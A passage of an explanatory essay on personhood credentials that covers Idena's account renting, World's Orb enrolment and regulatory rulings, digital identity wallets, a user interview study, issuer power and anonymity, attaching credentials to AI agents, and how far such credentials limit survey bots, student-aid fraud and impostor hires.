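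Idena's designers had tried to prevent people from selling accounts by locking a fifth of each account's earnings and closing the account if the locked money was withdrawn. Anyone who bought a key therefore risked the seller emptying and closing the account the next day. Renting avoided that risk, because the recruits had a reason to keep coming back to take the tests. One of the three researchers founded Idena and two of them own its currency, so they had reason to play down the failure, which makes their report of it more believable.

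A site can reduce the renting of credentials by limiting what each one can do there. Adler and colleagues expect that if one credential could open any number of verified accounts, "authentication farms" would appear, where people verify accounts all day and pass them to software. Workers already earn a fraction of a cent per CAPTCHA solving them for bots.

### World in 2026

World, formerly Worldcoin, is by far the largest of these systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded it. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises, and World issues a World ID to anyone it has not already enrolled. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider report, says that almost 18 million people had verified themselves with an Orb by April 2026. That is under 2% of the billion World aimed for when it launched in 2023.

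Adler and colleagues put World's count at 6 million in July 2024. If that figure is comparable with the later count of 18 million, World added 12 million people in 21 months. At that pace, it would need about 140 more years to reach a billion. People must visit an Orb in person to enroll. In June 2026, the company behind World told staff about layoffs.

Since enrolment is so low, World has been looking for uses that work even if only a minority of people have the credential. Tinder gives a badge to users who have verified themselves with an Orb, and World has linked its system to the document-signing service DocuSign. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes a set of banking tools that World launched in October 2026. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) cites a report that no bank was named as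 a customer.

World now also sells employers a check for video calls. Torpey says the software compares the Orb's photo of the user, which the user's phone stores, with a live selfie and with frames from the Zoom call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the person's video for 24 hours, or up to 30 days if the employer prefers.

This is stronger than a personhood credential alone, because it ties the enrolled face to the face on the call. A longer-lasting badge is weaker, since somebody else could use the account while the badge is still valid. The launch partners include the investment firms Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm have bought World's currency, so their interest is weak evidence that employers in general want the product. None of the five named partners is a college.

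### What regulators objected to

World has also faced data-protection rulings over its payments to people. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country, because it had obtained consent by offering people its currency. In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission ordered it to stop and called the payments "undue influence". World could address both objections by ending the payments.

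Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024, finding its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Ending the payments would not resolve that objection. Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against World. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had lifted their restrictions.

World's plan to put Orbs in clients' offices again raises the question of consent, because an employee whose manager asks for an iris scan may feel no freer to refuse than someone offered money.

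Governments could avoid scanners by building on documents that people already have. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold official credentials. British Columbia was already issuing a "Person Credential" that year. A wallet does not automatically give its holder unlinkable pseudonyms, because websites could match up the holder's visits if the wallet showed them all the same number. Estonia's digital identity card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online but does not hide who is signing.

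Software for private identity proofs is becoming easier to get. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes tools for making zero-knowledge proofs on a phone, for uses such as age checks.

### What users want

Ide and Sharma compared 15 existing systems, looking at app-store reviews, technical documents and how easy it was to sign up. They then interviewed 23 people online and had them think aloud while sketching a personhood credential they would be willing to use.

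The participants were sceptical, partly because they couldn't tell what might go wrong with a new technology. Their willingness to use it depended on what data they had to hand over and whether the service involved money, health or government. They also cared whether a government or a company issued the credential, and whether they enrolled in person or online. Some thought it would be fairer to honest online game players and survey respondents, who would not have to compete with fake ones.

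Several of the participants' design ideas would make it harder to rent out a credential, including expiry dates and regular biometric checks that the right person is still using it. But those checks would mean handling more of the data that made participants uneasy. Participants also wanted the government to supervise issuers. Interviews with 23 people can reveal reasons for distrust but not how common those reasons are, and people who sketch an imaginary product may behave differently when a website asks for a real scan.

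### Power, access and anonymity

A single issuer would decide who counts as a person online. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create them for people who don't exist. Independent audits would make these abuses harder to hide. Adler and colleagues also propose having several issuers, so that nobody has to trust any particular one. This would loosen the limit on accounts per person, because someone enrolled with three issuers could open three accounts at a site that accepts them all. A site can tighten the limit by accepting only issuers whose members can't overlap much, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

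The proposal's origins make the question of power more pressing. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, and the paper's acknowledgments include a World employee who explained how such systems work. However, the paper states that it endorses no particular system, and its arguments for having several issuers are also arguments against World becoming dominant.

About 850 million people have no official identity document, so credentials that require one would exclude them. Credentials that require a scanner would exclude people who live far from one. Adler and colleagues suggest that websites use credentials to unlock extra features instead of requiring them for the basic service. Websites have little choice while so few people have credentials. If 2% of honest users have one and bots have none, lacking a credential has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which is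 almost no evidence that a user is a bot. If nearly everyone had one, lacking it would be strong evidence, and people who refused on principle would look like bots.

Websites can still recognise visitors by their browsers, addresses and writing, whatever codes the visitors use. A dishonest site could also ask for a passport photo on the pretext of renewing the credential. Adding details to a proof makes its holder easier to find. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) allows for optional facts such as age or institutional affiliation. Ana is well hidden if she proves only that she is one of ten million people on a list, but she may be the only match if she also proves that she is 71 and enrolled at a particular small college.

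### Handing a credential to an AI agent

People increasingly have AI agents book, buy and negotiate for them, and many do so honestly. Adler and colleagues would let a holder attach a credential to an agent, so a marketplace knows a real person stands behind it. If the agent cheats, the marketplace can ban that person's code, which also bans every other agent using the same credential there. A buyer could not send ten agents posing as ten customers to push down a seller's price with lowball offers.

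A credential can't show that a human is typing, so sites that forbid agents would still need to look for other signs of automation, such as an account that is active at every hour of the day.

### Surveys, student aid and interviews

Credentials would work best against people who need many fake accounts and earn little from each. Suppose renting a credential costs $14 a month, the most Idena's members earned in one round. Westwood's survey program made about $1.45 per survey after model fees, so a cheat would need to complete ten surveys a month to cover the rent. A survey company could make the scheme unprofitable by allowing only five surveys a month per credential.

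Polls are harder to protect. Westwood calculated that 52 false respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led, and a determined campaign could recruit that many people who hold credentials.

Fake students are worth much more to a fraudster, at about $2,000 per refund, so the cost of renting a credential would hardly matter. The credential would still limit their numbers, since invented people can't enrol with an issuer. California's 116 community colleges received 1.2 million fraudulent applications. If each college checked credentials separately, each would see a different code for the same credential, so every lender could supply one fake applicant to each college. About 10,300 lenders could then produce 1.2 million applications. If all the colleges shared a single check, it would take 1.2 million lenders.

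The credential can't show that its holder is the person named on the form. A thief could use his own credential to apply in the name of a victim such as Tony Rice, once per site. The government needs to know who owes the money, so it has to check documents anyway. People willing to receive stolen refunds would probably lend their credentials too.

Employers would learn even less from a credential. The impostor KnowBe4 hired was a real person who could have obtained one honestly, then interviewed under his stolen name with a "Human" badge beside his face. Two employers also could not discover that they had hired the same man, because each would see a different code. Like a document check, a credential gives no evidence of who wrote an essay or an interview answer.
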